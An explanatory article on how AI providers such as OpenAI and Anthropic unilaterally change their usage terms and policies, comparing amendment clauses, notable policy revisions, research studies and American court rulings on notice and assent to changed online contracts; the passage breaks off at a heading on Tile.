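# Unilaterally amended AI usage terms and the legitimacy of private AI rulemaking

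## What are AI usage terms, and who can change them?

AI usage terms are the rules that the provider of an artificial intelligence system sets for its users. They normally consist of terms of use and a usage policy. The terms of use are a contract covering payment, ownership of what the system produces, liability, disputes and the closing of accounts. The usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, lists permitted and prohibited uses. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXSI, formerly xAI (Grok), each write both documents themselves and reserve the right to change them. An amendment clause is a term that lets one party change a contract without the other's separate agreement, and a change made this way is called a unilateral amendment.

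### One user and her documents

Suppose a software developer in Ohio opens a ChatGPT account in January 2026 and clicks through the sign-up page without reading the terms. During the year she trains a small model, hoping it will replace her ChatGPT subscription. She pastes the model's answers into ChatGPT, asks it to score them out of ten, and uses the scores to train her model further. In December she hears that this is forbidden.

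She accepted OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January, whose short list of prohibitions includes using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". She might argue that a hobby model serving one household competes with nobody, but the contract also obliges her to comply with OpenAI's usage policy and with "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies we make available to you". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective 20 November, forbid using the company's models to supply training signals, such as labels, scores and rankings, for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. This rule covers her project because her marks out of ten are scores and her model is a substitute for OpenAI's.

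Whether the rule changed is debatable. OpenAI describes the passage as a clarification of existing restrictions in its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). If it was, the developer was in breach from the start, but on her own reading of "compete", a use that was allowed in October was prohibited in November. OpenAI had earlier told users in *We’re updating our Usage Policies* (2026) that the previous version would stay in effect until the 20th.

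OpenAI's terms of use make its usage policy binding by referring to it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Because the terms don't reproduce the policy's text, OpenAI can change what a developer may do by editing the policy, without changing the terms.

Some contracts tie the usage policy to the terms more closely than others. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the United States "include" the usage policy, making it part of the contract. The 2025 version for the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland goes further and binds the user to both documents "including any changes made to them in accordance with the Terms". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* list the usage policy among the documents that "form part of these Terms", while its American terms only require users to comply with the policy. That difference could matter because OpenAI promises American users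 advance notice of changes to "these Terms", and it is unclear whether this covers edits to the usage policy. In practice, OpenAI published the November policy thirty days in advance.

Other documents apply alongside these two. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain rules for particular features and prevail over the main agreement where the two conflict. For instance, the terms of use give users ownership of output, but the service terms exclude ChatGPT's spoken output, which users may not use commercially. OpenAI also revised the service terms more recently, on 13 November 2026. Under Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), service-specific terms likewise prevail in a conflict. Google's terms refer users of its AI products to a separate Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, but the main terms include a ban on using AI-generated content to develop machine learning models, which would apply to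 the Ohio developer. Model-behaviour documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec are a different kind of text, which sets out how a model should act.

A usage policy can also apply to people who never opened an account with the provider. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including the end users of other companies' software built on Claude. Some customers get their own rules, while others, like the developer in Ohio, get the standard text. OpenAI may grant "specific partners" exceptions to certain restrictions case by case, and business agreements can contain express permissions that remain in force when the policy changes.

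### How users come to agree

In contract law, an offer is a proposal that the other side can turn into a contract by accepting it. Assent is the outward sign of acceptance, whatever the person privately thought. Sometimes the customer makes the offer. Under Anthropic's European terms, for example, a customer's subscription order is the offer, and the company accepts it by sending a confirmation email.

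Companies obtain assent to online contracts in two main ways. In a clickwrap agreement, the user clicks a button or ticks a box to accept. In a browsewrap agreement, the company posts its terms and declares that anyone who uses the site has accepted them. A user who has not read the terms may still be bound if she was on inquiry notice, meaning that the circumstances, such as a prominent link beside the sign-up button, would have led a reasonable person to look at them.

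Changes to an existing contract raise the same problem, and users are usually shown less. Most providers rely on continued-use assent, treating further use as acceptance of the new text. Some also ask for a click. An earlier European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 28 September 2025, or sooner for any user who acknowledged it within the service, so not clicking only delayed the new terms until that date.

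A material change is roughly one important enough to affect a user's rights or a reasonable user's decision to stay. Several providers promise notice only of material changes, but OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI do not define "material" in their terms. The provider is therefore the first to judge whether its own change is material.

### The amendment clauses compared

The last contract in the set is SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October. The table compares the American or general texts with the European ones on the notice promised, the reasons allowed for a change, its timing, and the remedy for a user who objects.

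| Terms | Notice | Reasons | Timing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, US | At least 30 days, by email or in the product, if a change "materially adversely" affects the user | Open list of examples | All other changes: on posting | Stop using the service |
| OpenAI, Europe | The same 30 days, with the date of effect | Open list of examples | Going forward only | Stop using the service |
| Anthropic, US | Posting or some other notice; no fixed period | "At our discretion", with examples | On continued access after posting or notice | Stop using the service |
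| Anthropic, EEA and Switzerland | At least 30 days if a change is likely to affect use or legal rights; less for legal or security reasons | Open list of examples | After the notice period | End the contract, with a partial refund |
| Google, US | "Reasonable advance notice" of material changes, except for new features and urgent cases | Three listed grounds | No fixed period | Remove content and stop using the services |
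| SpaceXSI, general | A new date at the top of the page, for material changes | None required | On continued use | Stop using the service |
| SpaceXSI, Europe | "Proportionate measures, if required", in advance | When "necessary", as after a change of law | On continued use without objection | Object, and stop using the service |

OpenAI's promise of thirty days' notice is the firmest of the American ones, but it depends on the word "materially". If the company regards an edit as a clarification, the clause lets it take effect on posting. SpaceXSI promises the least. To notice a change, a Grok user would have to keep checking the page and remember the old date. The clause refers to an "Effective" date, but the page now shows a "Last Updated" date instead. The company on the other side of the contract can change too. The April version of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) was an agreement with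 X.AI LLC, while the October version names SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC.

Anthropic's American clause is nearly as loose as SpaceXSI's, but the company has sometimes done more than the clause requires. It announced its *Usage policy update* (2025) a month before the new rules took effect. Anthropic also offers email alerts for changes to its usage policy and commercial terms, but it does not list alerts for the consumer terms, which contain the usage policy.

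The lists of reasons restrain the providers very little. OpenAI and Anthropic present theirs only as examples, so they can rely on other reasons too. Google doesn't present its list that way, but its first ground covers changes in "how we do business", which would fit almost any company decision.

The timing of a change matters most when a dispute has already begun. OpenAI's European terms limit changes to the relationship "going forward", so a new term should not apply to an earlier dispute. The American terms lack this wording, and their arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, covers claims that arose before the terms existed. SpaceXSI applies its clauses on governing law and choice of court to "pending and future disputes", in Europe as well as elsewhere.

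A user who objects to new terms usually has to leave. The one real exception is that OpenAI's American users can reject an update to the arbitration terms within thirty days of its taking effect and remain customers under the last version they agreed to. They have no such option for the usage policy. Leaving can also cost money. Under Anthropic's American terms, a subscriber who refuses new terms must stop using the service and gets no refund on cancellation, so she loses the rest of the period she has paid for. A European subscriber who bought through Anthropic's website is refunded for the unused time.

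Anthropic promises its American subscribers thirty days' notice before a fee increase, and no increase during the current term. It makes neither promise about changes to what they may do with the product. The reason may only be that a price increase is easy to identify, while rule changes range from minor to major, but a company that can give notice of price increases could also give notice of rule changes.

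Providers can also restrict users without amending their terms, by changing the service. Anthropic may modify its service for American users "at any time without notice", and if a model starts refusing a request, the effect on the user is much the same as a new prohibition. The European version of Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) is stricter, committing Google to change its services only for "valid reasons" and, except in urgent cases, to email users in advance about changes that harm their access or use.

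### What two studies of the terms found

Two research groups collected AI providers' terms in November 2025 and compared them. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as a consumer in the European Union would encounter them. They gathered 21 documents, excluding linked pages that the terms did not make part of the contract. For each service, two annotators separately answered 59 questions about the terms. Their answers differed 86 times, mostly because one had recorded something the other had not, and they settled each case with a colleague experienced in legal texts. That is a fair amount of disagreement for trained readers told to record only factual statements, and an ordinary customer would presumably do worse.

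None of the six providers clearly described what its service would do, and all disclaimed any assurance of quality. All made users solely responsible for both inputs and outputs, under threat of suspension or termination, without explaining how users could control what the model produces. All but DeepSeek barred users from training models on outputs. The researchers argue that such terms are potentially unfair under European consumer law. They also point out that notice of new terms does little to protect customers when the provider has never specified the service and may change it without warning.

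Pandit and colleagues report that all six services allowed changes to their terms at any time and gave consumers thirty days to accept or leave. But Anthropic's American terms set no such period, and Google's require only "reasonable" notice. Much of this difference arises because the study examined the terms from Europe. Even there, the finding is too broad, since OpenAI limits the thirty days to materially adverse changes and Anthropic makes exceptions for legal and security reasons.

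The other study, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), focuses more on what the rules forbid. It compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers listed each clause in Anthropic's terms, which they judged the most comprehensive, then checked the other four providers' terms against the list, adding whatever was missing. Their summary has fifteen broad categories of restriction, of which only four appeared in all five providers' terms: illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, child safety and abuse of the platform. Anthropic's terms covered all fifteen, which may partly be a result of the method, because the researchers drew the categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's headings.

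Davidson and colleagues worry mainly that the terms could obstruct research. OpenAI required its own approval for national security uses, which could catch academic work on terrorism, and they found no direct link for requesting it. Anthropic restricted systems that infer people's emotions, a common aim in computational social science. Psychologists who deceive participants as part of an approved experiment could not tell whether rules against deception applied to them. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would expressly permit genuine research under ethical oversight. They did not interview affected researchers, so the study shows where the wording could obstruct a project but not how often it has.

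Changes to the terms make the uncertainty worse, because a grant may commit a team to work that the provider later prohibits. Davidson and colleagues complain that providers update their terms "at random intervals", and OpenAI's changelog supports this, with fourteen entries between February 2021 and October 2026 and gaps ranging from two weeks to more than a year. The researchers also say that terms typically become stricter over time. That may be right, but they compared five providers at a single date, so their data cannot show a change over time.

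### Validity and legitimacy

The developer in Ohio can dispute the rule against her scoring on two grounds. She can deny that it binds her, perhaps because she never saw the November policy or never did anything that counts as agreeing to it. That is a question of legal validity, which courts decide under contract law and consumer statutes. Or she can accept that the rule binds her but object that OpenAI had no right to make it in this way, for so many people, without asking any of them. That objection is about legitimacy, the rightfulness of making rules for others. Whether users believe in a provider's authority is a separate question, since people can defer to or resent a rule-maker whether or not it has the right to rule.

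A change to the terms can be legally enforceable but illegitimate, or the reverse. A provider might give every customer two months' notice, collect a click of acceptance from each, and then forbid using its chatbot to support some lawful cause, without giving a reason. A court might well enforce the ban because the customers clicked, but they could still ask what entitles the company to decide such a thing. Another provider might discover that its model gives dangerous help to people making pathogens and post a ban the same day without emailing anyone. That ban is easy to defend, even if a court later refuses to enforce it against a user who had no notice. In the developer's case, thirty days' warning helps OpenAI legally, because it bears on whether she had notice and kept using the service. It does less for legitimacy, since she could read the rule in advance but had no say in it.

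## How have AI providers changed their rules, and how were users told?

OpenAI gave the developer in Ohio thirty days' notice of its November 2026 policy. It made a more important change in January 2024 with far less publicity.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The next version left those words out and kept a narrower ban on developing or using weapons. In its changelog, OpenAI said the update was intended "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance" and did not mention the military. The Intercept, a news site, reported the deletion two days later. OpenAI then said that it had wanted easy-to-remember principles and that some national security work was compatible with its mission.

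The update changed the rule as well as the wording, because a contractor writing payroll software for an army would have broken the old policy but not the new one. Existing customers lost nothing, except any who had chosen OpenAI because of the ban, and they had no way to keep the old policy. OpenAI later took back some control. By October 2025 its policy prohibited national security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval", and the November 2026 version added law enforcement. The limits on such work now depend largely on individual approvals and contracts, which were also the subject of a later dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

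### OpenAI's rule on legal and medical advice

OpenAI's next major revision took effect on 29 October 2025. It prohibited using OpenAI's services to give people "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. OpenAI had published the text by 3 October, at least 26 days before it took effect. A notice at the top of the page linked to the previous version, and readers could fill in a form to hear about later updates.

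Rumours then spread on LinkedIn that ChatGPT could no longer give legal or medical advice. Some lawyers agreed, and the law firm KJK (2025) told clients the ban covered drafting or interpreting legal documents for a specific case. Another firm, Baker Donelson, called the updates "significant" in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* but said the tools would keep answering such questions as before. OpenAI denied that anything had changed. Its head of medical AI, Karan Singhal, said ChatGPT had never been a substitute for expert advice and could still help people understand medical and legal topics, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*.

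The old text mostly supports OpenAI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported on archived screenshots from March 2025 that already contained the restriction. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) also concluded that the update was "more a change in wording", which helped protect the company from liability. But Singhal was talking about what ChatGPT does, while the policy governs what users may do, and a model can answer questions that its users aren't permitted to ask. OpenAI also described the October update as creating "a universal set of policies" for all its products. A company can extend a rule without rewording it by moving it from a list for some services to a list for all of them.

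In November 2026 OpenAI rewrote the rule to cover "building or offering AI tools that provide others with" such advice. The rule now clearly does not apply to a tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own lease. The new version also forbids users to suggest that the AI holds professional credentials. This may be because of a similar California law, in force since January 2026, that Baker Donelson had pointed out. The rewording settles much of the previous year's argument in users' favour, but OpenAI's changelog and its summary of the update do not expressly mention it.

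### Anthropic's 2025 usage policy

Anthropic announced its 2025 revision on 15 August, and it took effect a month later. The revision tightened some rules and loosened others. It added a section on hacking because models could now carry out long computer tasks by themselves and the company had found people misusing them. It also replaced a ban on all lobbying and campaign content with narrower bans on deception, disruption of democratic processes and voter targeting. Users had complained that the old rule obstructed policy research and civic education.

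Anthropic said that its new wording on law enforcement did "not change what is allowed or prohibited". It likewise said it was "clarifying" that its requirements for high-risk uses, such as legal and financial advice, applied only to output for consumers. A supplier that had read the old text as covering its business clients no longer had to provide human review for those clients. The announcement left out at least one edit. AIChief's *Anthropic Expands Safety Rules for Claude AI*, relaying a report in The Verge, noted that the policy now named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier policy already prohibited weapons in general, so this edit probably banned nothing new.

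### Training on consumer chats

Anthropic also changed its data rules that autumn. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, published on 28 August 2025, it said that it would train models on consumers' chats and coding sessions if they allowed it, and keep the data of those who did for five years. Everyone else would stay on the thirty-day retention period that Anthropic had introduced in *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*. Anthropic said the change would improve its models and strengthen safeguards against scams and abuse. Business customers were exempt.

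Anthropic emailed users and showed them a pop-up. TechYes described the pop-up as having a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print underneath, a switch for training that was preset to "On". Anthropic later moved the deadline from 28 September to 8 October and listed the new date among "two minor updates" in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The announcement is still dated August but now gives only the later deadline, so readers cannot tell from it that the deadline moved.

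Anthropic said it was "giving users the choice", while Thurrott's *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Chat Transcripts* reported training "by default". *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms, described a move to opt-out from an opt-in system in which Anthropic trained only on the data of users who had switched the setting on. Each description is partly right. Users had to make a selection to continue after 8 October, so Anthropic did not treat silence as agreement, but a user who pressed the obvious button agreed to training. Such defaults probably matter a great deal. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of training.

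Still, users could opt out and remain customers, which none of the conduct rules allowed. They could also change their minds later. Wheeler points out, however, that Anthropic may still process the flagged or reported conversations of people who opt out. The new terms applied only to new chats and old ones that users resumed, so Anthropic avoided the problem that the photo site Photobucket faced when it applied its AI terms to pictures already in storage.

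### Subscription logins and identity checks

In early 2026 Anthropic enforced a restriction before stating it explicitly. Some subscribers were using their Claude logins to run third-party agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. Subscriptions were attractive for this because they cost a flat fee, whereas developers who use Anthropic's programming interface pay by usage. According to the website AI Hackers, Anthropic blocked tools that posed as its own coding program on 9 January. It did not publish wording against using subscription credentials in agents such as OpenClaw until 18 February. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* treated this as a clarification, and Anthropic maintained that nothing had changed.

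From 4 April, subscribers who wanted to keep using OpenClaw had to pay by usage. Guavy's *Anthropic Restricts Third-Party Access to Claude AI Platform* reports that Anthropic said it needed to manage capacity, and puts the cost of a heavy day's use at $1,000 to $5,000. These three sites are minor, and the cost estimate in particular deserves caution. The last step is better documented, because Anthropic wrote a ban on services that "route requests through consumer subscriptions" into its November usage policy. Anthropic may have considered the practice forbidden all along, but subscribers whose tools stopped working in January did not get an explicit rule until February.

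Anthropic introduced its identity-check language in a privacy policy effective 8 July 2026, which covers "Verification Data". In its summary, Anthropic says it "may ask you to confirm your age or identity" to keep its services safe. The passage is about data collection and handling, but in it Anthropic also tells consumers that their access may depend on proving who they are. The summary includes no alternative for people who would rather not. Anthropic ends it by saying that its "commitments haven't" changed, referring to those on selling data, advertising and control over training.

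### The revisions of late 2026

Anthropic published its next usage policy on 8 October 2026, five weeks before it took effect. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the updates "are intended to clarify existing rules". The company cited Claude's longer, more independent work and new patterns of misuse, such as networks of fabricated news sites. It said it had already prohibited those networks under several headings and was now combining the rules in one section.

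Rijo (2026) compared the old and new texts in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* and found several substantive differences. The new text drops the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting", which the 2025 revision had kept, and no longer treats automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use requiring human review and disclosure. It also lowers the threshold for enforcement. Anthropic could previously suspend an account "if we learn that you have violated" the policy, and may now do so "if we suspect that you may have violated" it. The new text adds two milder penalties, warning a user and limiting access. In practice the company probably always acted on strong suspicion, but under the old text a user suspended by mistake could have pointed out that the condition for suspension was not met, because there had been no violation.

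The public argument was about a different rule, which prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reported that a screenshot on X had drawn attention to it. Critics asked whether software should be treated like a person, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026). Anthropic replied that it meant only "extreme cases" with "no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). Sood adds that Claude would enforce the rule mainly by ending conversations. However, the policy's general enforcement clause makes no exception for this rule, so under the policy Anthropic may also close an account for breaking it.

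OpenAI's November policy broadened a rule in a similar way. The 2025 version prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" in areas such as insurance and housing without human review. The 2026 version refers to "high-stakes actions", including transactions and submissions. Before the change, someone who let an agent file insurance claims without review could have argued that filing a form is not a decision. OpenAI says only that it "clarified" its requirements. It was more direct about new requirements for model routers and gateways, which give their own customers access to OpenAI's models. These services now need OpenAI's approval and, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), must investigate suspected violations.

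### The changes compared

| Change | Subject | Direction | Time given | How users could learn of it | Choice besides leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024: military use | Conduct | Looser | Not recorded | Changelog, press | None |
| OpenAI, October 2025: professional advice | Conduct | Disputed | At least 26 days | Notice on the policy page | None |
| Anthropic, September 2025: usage policy | Conduct | Both | 31 days | Announcement on its website | None |
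| Anthropic, August to October 2025: training on chats | Data | More freedom for the company | 41 days, extended from 31 | Email and pop-up | Refuse training |
| Anthropic, February 2026: subscription logins | Conduct | Disputed | Not recorded | Published wording, after a technical block | Pay by usage, from April |
| Anthropic, July 2026: identity checks | Data and access | Tighter | Not recorded | Online summary | None described |
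| Anthropic, November 2026: usage policy | Conduct | Both | 35 days | Announcement, email on request | None |
| OpenAI, November 2026: usage policy | Conduct | Mostly tighter | 30 days | Changelog and help page | Exceptions for approved partners |

Anthropic presented only the data change to each user individually. A company can let each user decide whether to allow training, but a ban on writing malware would be useless if users could opt out. This explains why conduct rules come without a choice, but not why users should have to find out about them from a web page.

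The cases also complicate Davidson and colleagues' suggestion that terms become stricter over time. Anthropic loosened its political rules twice in fifteen months while tightening others. When a provider loosens a rule, people other than its customers may have the most reason to object. Voters whom a campaign profiles with Claude, for example, have no contract with Anthropic and receive no notice.

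### Clarification and change

Providers described most of these updates at least partly as clarifications. Strictly, a clarification makes a rule easier to understand without altering which uses are allowed. An update that allows a previously prohibited use, or prohibits a previously allowed one, is a change. By these definitions, deleting the military ban was a change, while naming nuclear weapons in a policy that already banned weapons was a clarification.

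The test is harder to apply when the old rule was vague, as the word "compete" was in the Ohio developer's case. If a sensible reader could have thought the old wording allowed a use that the new wording clearly forbids, the rule has changed for that reader. OpenAI can say that it always read "compete" broadly and has now written that reading down, but users could see only the text, not how the company interpreted or enforced it.

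If clarifying a vague rule counted as changing it, a provider would only have to give notice and apply the new wording from a stated date, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in November. A provider might object that clarifying a vague rule always means choosing between readings, and that treating every clarification as a change would discourage companies from making their policies clearer. This would be a good objection if the requirements were severe.

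Whether a provider labels an amendment a clarification or a change matters most for what users did earlier. Last month's use was permitted if the rule has since changed, but if the rule has only become clearer, that use was already a breach and the provider may suspend the account for it. Even a true clarification has practical effects. Writing in the German trade press, Cornelißen (2026) warned teams building products on Claude, in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, that a customer or their own legal department could now hold the explicit wording against them.

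### How often the documents change

Well-known cases are a biased sample, because somebody had to notice them. Tao and colleagues instead looked for every edit they could find in AI companies' privacy policies. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to collect 74 versions of the policies up to August 2025, along with 115 supplementary documents. The study covers 11 providers, though for Google and Meta it uses only AI-specific supplements, because their main policies cover the whole business.

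The researchers found the edits by splitting each version into sentences and matching them by similarity with sentences in the previous version. They counted a sentence as modified if it had a close counterpart, deleted if it had disappeared, and added if it had no predecessor. This produced 3,463 edits, most of them additions. Two researchers then sorted the edits by subject, agreeing on 92.8% of them before settling the rest. The method counts a corrected phrase and a new use of personal data as one edit each, so the total shows how much editing took place but not how important the edits were.

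OpenAI's privacy policy went through 22 versions between February 2021 and June 2025, or about one every two and a half months. Anthropic's went through 13 in a little over two years. The policies averaged 3,346 words, about 54% more than general software policies in 2019, though the comparison is loose because other companies' policies have probably grown since then too. The median reading level rose from 14.8 years of American schooling in 2023 to 15.7 in 2025, roughly that of a final-year university student. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020) provides a much broader record of policies from before the chatbot era, covering more than 130,000 websites over two decades.

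Vagueness fell slightly. The share of sentences containing at least one hedging word, such as "might" or "sometimes", dropped from 81% in 2023 to 75% in 2025. But some edits made the wording vaguer. Mistral, a French provider, once said that it used "best practices" to filter personal information out of its data, and later changed this to "good practices". Tao and colleagues also found providers replacing references to particular laws with broader phrases. A user would have to compare the versions line by line to find edits like these.

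Tao and colleagues compared the edits with a timeline of 18 events and concluded that product launches and regulators' actions were the main drivers. Timing alone is fairly weak evidence of cause, especially when companies release products so often, but some of the links are plausible. For example, after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over alleged breaches of data protection law, OpenAI added clearer disclosures about training and gave users more control over it.

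## When do American courts hold users to terms changed after they signed up?

American courts usually hold a user to changed terms if the company gave her reasonable notice of the change and she then did something that showed agreement. An amendment clause in the original contract does not normally remove either requirement. Courts apply the test to each user separately, so the same change may bind one user and not another. None of the cases below concerns an AI provider's usage policy, but a court would probably apply the same contract law to such a policy.

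### Notice and assent

American contract law is mostly state law, which federal courts apply when they hear these disputes. Many of the leading rulings come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states. Under California law, a revised contract is only an offer until the customer accepts it, and whoever wants to enforce the revision must prove that the customer accepted.

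Courts first ask whether the user had notice of the new terms. She did if she actually knew about them, however she found out. If she did not know, the court asks whether she was on inquiry notice, which depends on such things as the size and position of the text and whether she had reason to expect it. In *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* (31 August 2026), the Ninth Circuit found that people who bought alarm equipment online had not agreed to the seller's terms. SimpliSafe had mentioned the terms in small grey text, some way from a "Place order" button with lettering about twice the size, although it had put a warning about saving card details in larger, darker type just above.

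The court then looks for assent. The user must do something that a reasonable observer would take as acceptance, and the company must have explained which action counts. The Ninth Circuit's *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025) is a precedent for that rule. One of SimpliSafe's forms said customers agreed "by submitting this number", but the button read only "Next", and the judges thought this could easily confuse people. A user who does show agreement cannot avoid a term by saying she never read it.

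One member of the *Godun* panel disliked how this test has developed and wrote separately to urge a "more sensical approach", according to Melcher, Culp and Grandin in *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*.

SimpliSafe and JustAnswer both dealt with people who were viewing a web page. An existing customer may not see any page when the terms change, which makes notice and assent harder to prove.

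### Why the cases are about arbitration

Nearly all the rulings concern arbitration clauses, which often come with a class action waiver that stops customers from suing as a group. Few people would bring a case alone over a small loss, so a company that can enforce both may escape most of its potential liability. The law firm White & Case, in *Federal court denies arbitration in putative class action against crypto platform*, calls the combination "a critical tool for reducing litigation risk".

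When customers sue, the company asks the judge to send the case to arbitration. No one has to arbitrate unless they agreed to, so the judge must first decide which version of the terms the customer accepted. A company that loses this argument can appeal immediately, which is partly why so many of the rulings come from appeals courts. Disputes over usage policies rarely reach an appeals court, because a provider that thinks a user has broken a rule can close the account without asking a judge.

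In one case, notice and continued use were enough for a changed term unrelated to arbitration. In 2014 a California court dismissed a claim against Instagram, which had given itself wider rights over users' pictures. According to BakerHostetler's *When Can Online Terms of Use and Privacy Policies Be Changed* (2014), the plaintiff kept using Instagram after it notified her that doing so would count as acceptance. The arbitration cases are therefore a reasonable guide to usage policies, although a judge might look harder at a clause that takes away the right to sue than at a ban on scoring a model's answers.

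### From Douglas to Jackson

Joe Douglas had long-distance telephone service with AOL. Talk America took over the service and posted a revised contract on its website, with extra charges, an arbitration clause and a class action waiver. Douglas used the service for four years without knowing the terms had changed. When he brought a class action, the trial judge ordered him to arbitrate, but in *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007) the Ninth Circuit overturned the order.

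The appeal judges reasoned that Douglas could not have accepted an offer he did not know about. Stanford CIS (2007), a university centre for internet law, quotes their central holding that parties "have no obligation to check the terms on a periodic basis". Otherwise a customer would have to visit the website every day and compare every word with her existing contract. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2007) noted that the judges also said Douglas would have had no reason to look at the contract even if he had visited the website.

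Lawyers could not tell how far the ruling in *Douglas v. Talk America* reached. In *Douglas v. Talk America Revisited* (2007), the law professor Eric Goldman wrote that it might end the practice of amending contracts by posting new terms, but that the judges had been "cagey" about the sequence of events and the contract terms. Talk America asked for a rehearing and disputed the judges' acceptance of Douglas's account of the original contract, according to Fenwick (2007). FindLaw's *The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit Rightly Holds That* (2007) welcomed the result but criticized the court for not discussing what kind of notice would be adequate.

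The Ninth Circuit settled one of these doubts in *Stover v. Experian Holdings, Inc.* (2020). Rachel Stover bought a credit-score subscription in 2014 and cancelled it a month later. Under Experian's amendment clause, each visit to its website counted as acceptance of the terms then in force. She visited once more in 2018, the day before she sued. By then Experian had exempted some credit-reporting claims from arbitration, so Stover wanted the new terms to apply and Experian opposed this.

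The judges held that the visit did not bring the 2018 terms into effect, because Stover had not shown that she knew of them. For a change to bind, they said, "both parties to the contract—not just the drafting party—must have notice" and an opportunity to review it. Otherwise, a company with an amendment clause could bind people to new terms daily or even hourly. The 2014 version therefore applied, and Stover had to arbitrate. The rule protects customers from surprise, but it also stops them from relying on a change they had not heard about.

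In 2022, two trial judges in northern California reached different results on whether changed terms bound users, because the companies had announced their changes differently. In *Sifuentes v. Dropbox*, the judge refused to enforce the arbitration clause because the file-storage company had emailed users about its new terms but could not show that the plaintiff had opened the message. In *Alkutkar v. Bumble*, the judge sent the case to arbitration because the dating app had required users to click through a notice before they could continue using it.

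In the Ninth Circuit's *Jackson v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2023), Amazon failed at an earlier stage because it could not prove it had notified the plaintiff of its new terms. Jackson, a delivery driver, alleged that the company had spied on drivers' private Facebook groups. He had accepted terms in 2016 that let Amazon modify the agreement "at any time by providing notice", according to *Amazon Screws Up Its TOS Amendments (Again)* (2023) on Eric Goldman's blog. Amazon wanted to rely on a broader arbitration clause from 2019, which it said it had emailed to all drivers. Courthouse News reported that Amazon produced neither a copy of the email nor any evidence that Jackson had received it. The judges put the burden of proof on Amazon and applied the 2016 terms.

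In *Miller v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2023), a case brought by other Amazon drivers, the Ninth Circuit treated most of the plaintiffs as having accepted the 2019 terms because they had used the app or made deliveries after receiving an email that October. Amazon still could not force them into arbitration, for unrelated reasons. The two cases suggest that an email followed by continued use can bind users to new terms if the company keeps good records.

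### Binance and the clause that allowed posting

Five customers opened accounts with Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 2017 and 2018. The terms they accepted expressly let Binance amend the agreement by announcing changes on its website "without any individual notice to you", and continued use would count as acceptance. In February 2019 Binance posted terms that required arbitration in Singapore. Customers later sued it for allegedly selling unregistered securities.

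Judge Andrew Carter of the Southern District of New York ruled twice on Binance's arbitration clause. In his first opinion, *Anderson v. Binance* (March 2025), he applied California law and found that posting the clause had not given the customers notice of it. Binance had not contacted them individually or told them where to look for amendments, and it could not show that it had "announced" the clause, as its own terms required.

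Binance relied on a case about Golden 1, a credit union that had added an arbitration clause through its online statements. A Golden 1 customer had agreed to receive documents online, and the credit union had emailed him that his statement was ready. He never opened it, and the email didn't mention arbitration, but the judge in that case held him to the clause. Carter found it decisive that Golden 1's customer knew where important information would arrive and got a message when it did, while Binance's customers had no such prompt.

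Carter also found that the Binance customers had learned of the clause by mid-2020, because their first complaint mentioned it. Other courts had held that people who discover terms through litigation and keep using the product accept them, so customers who kept trading risked being bound by the clause. The plaintiffs later dropped all claims arising on or after 20 February 2019, the date of the new terms. Binance told The Block that the plaintiffs were right to drop them (*Judge blocks Binance from pushing class action suits over token sales*, 2026).

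In his second opinion, on 26 February 2026, Carter refused to send the remaining claims to arbitration. White & Case report that he again found that posting the changed terms was not enough notice. He added that the clause would not have covered claims from before 2019 even if the customers had known about it. The class action waiver also failed, because Binance had put the words in a heading and never explained them. Only those older claims remained, so Carter could have decided the case on retroactivity alone. But his view of posting closely follows *Stover* and shows that a court may disregard a clause in which customers agree in advance to go without notice.

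### Tile and the mass email

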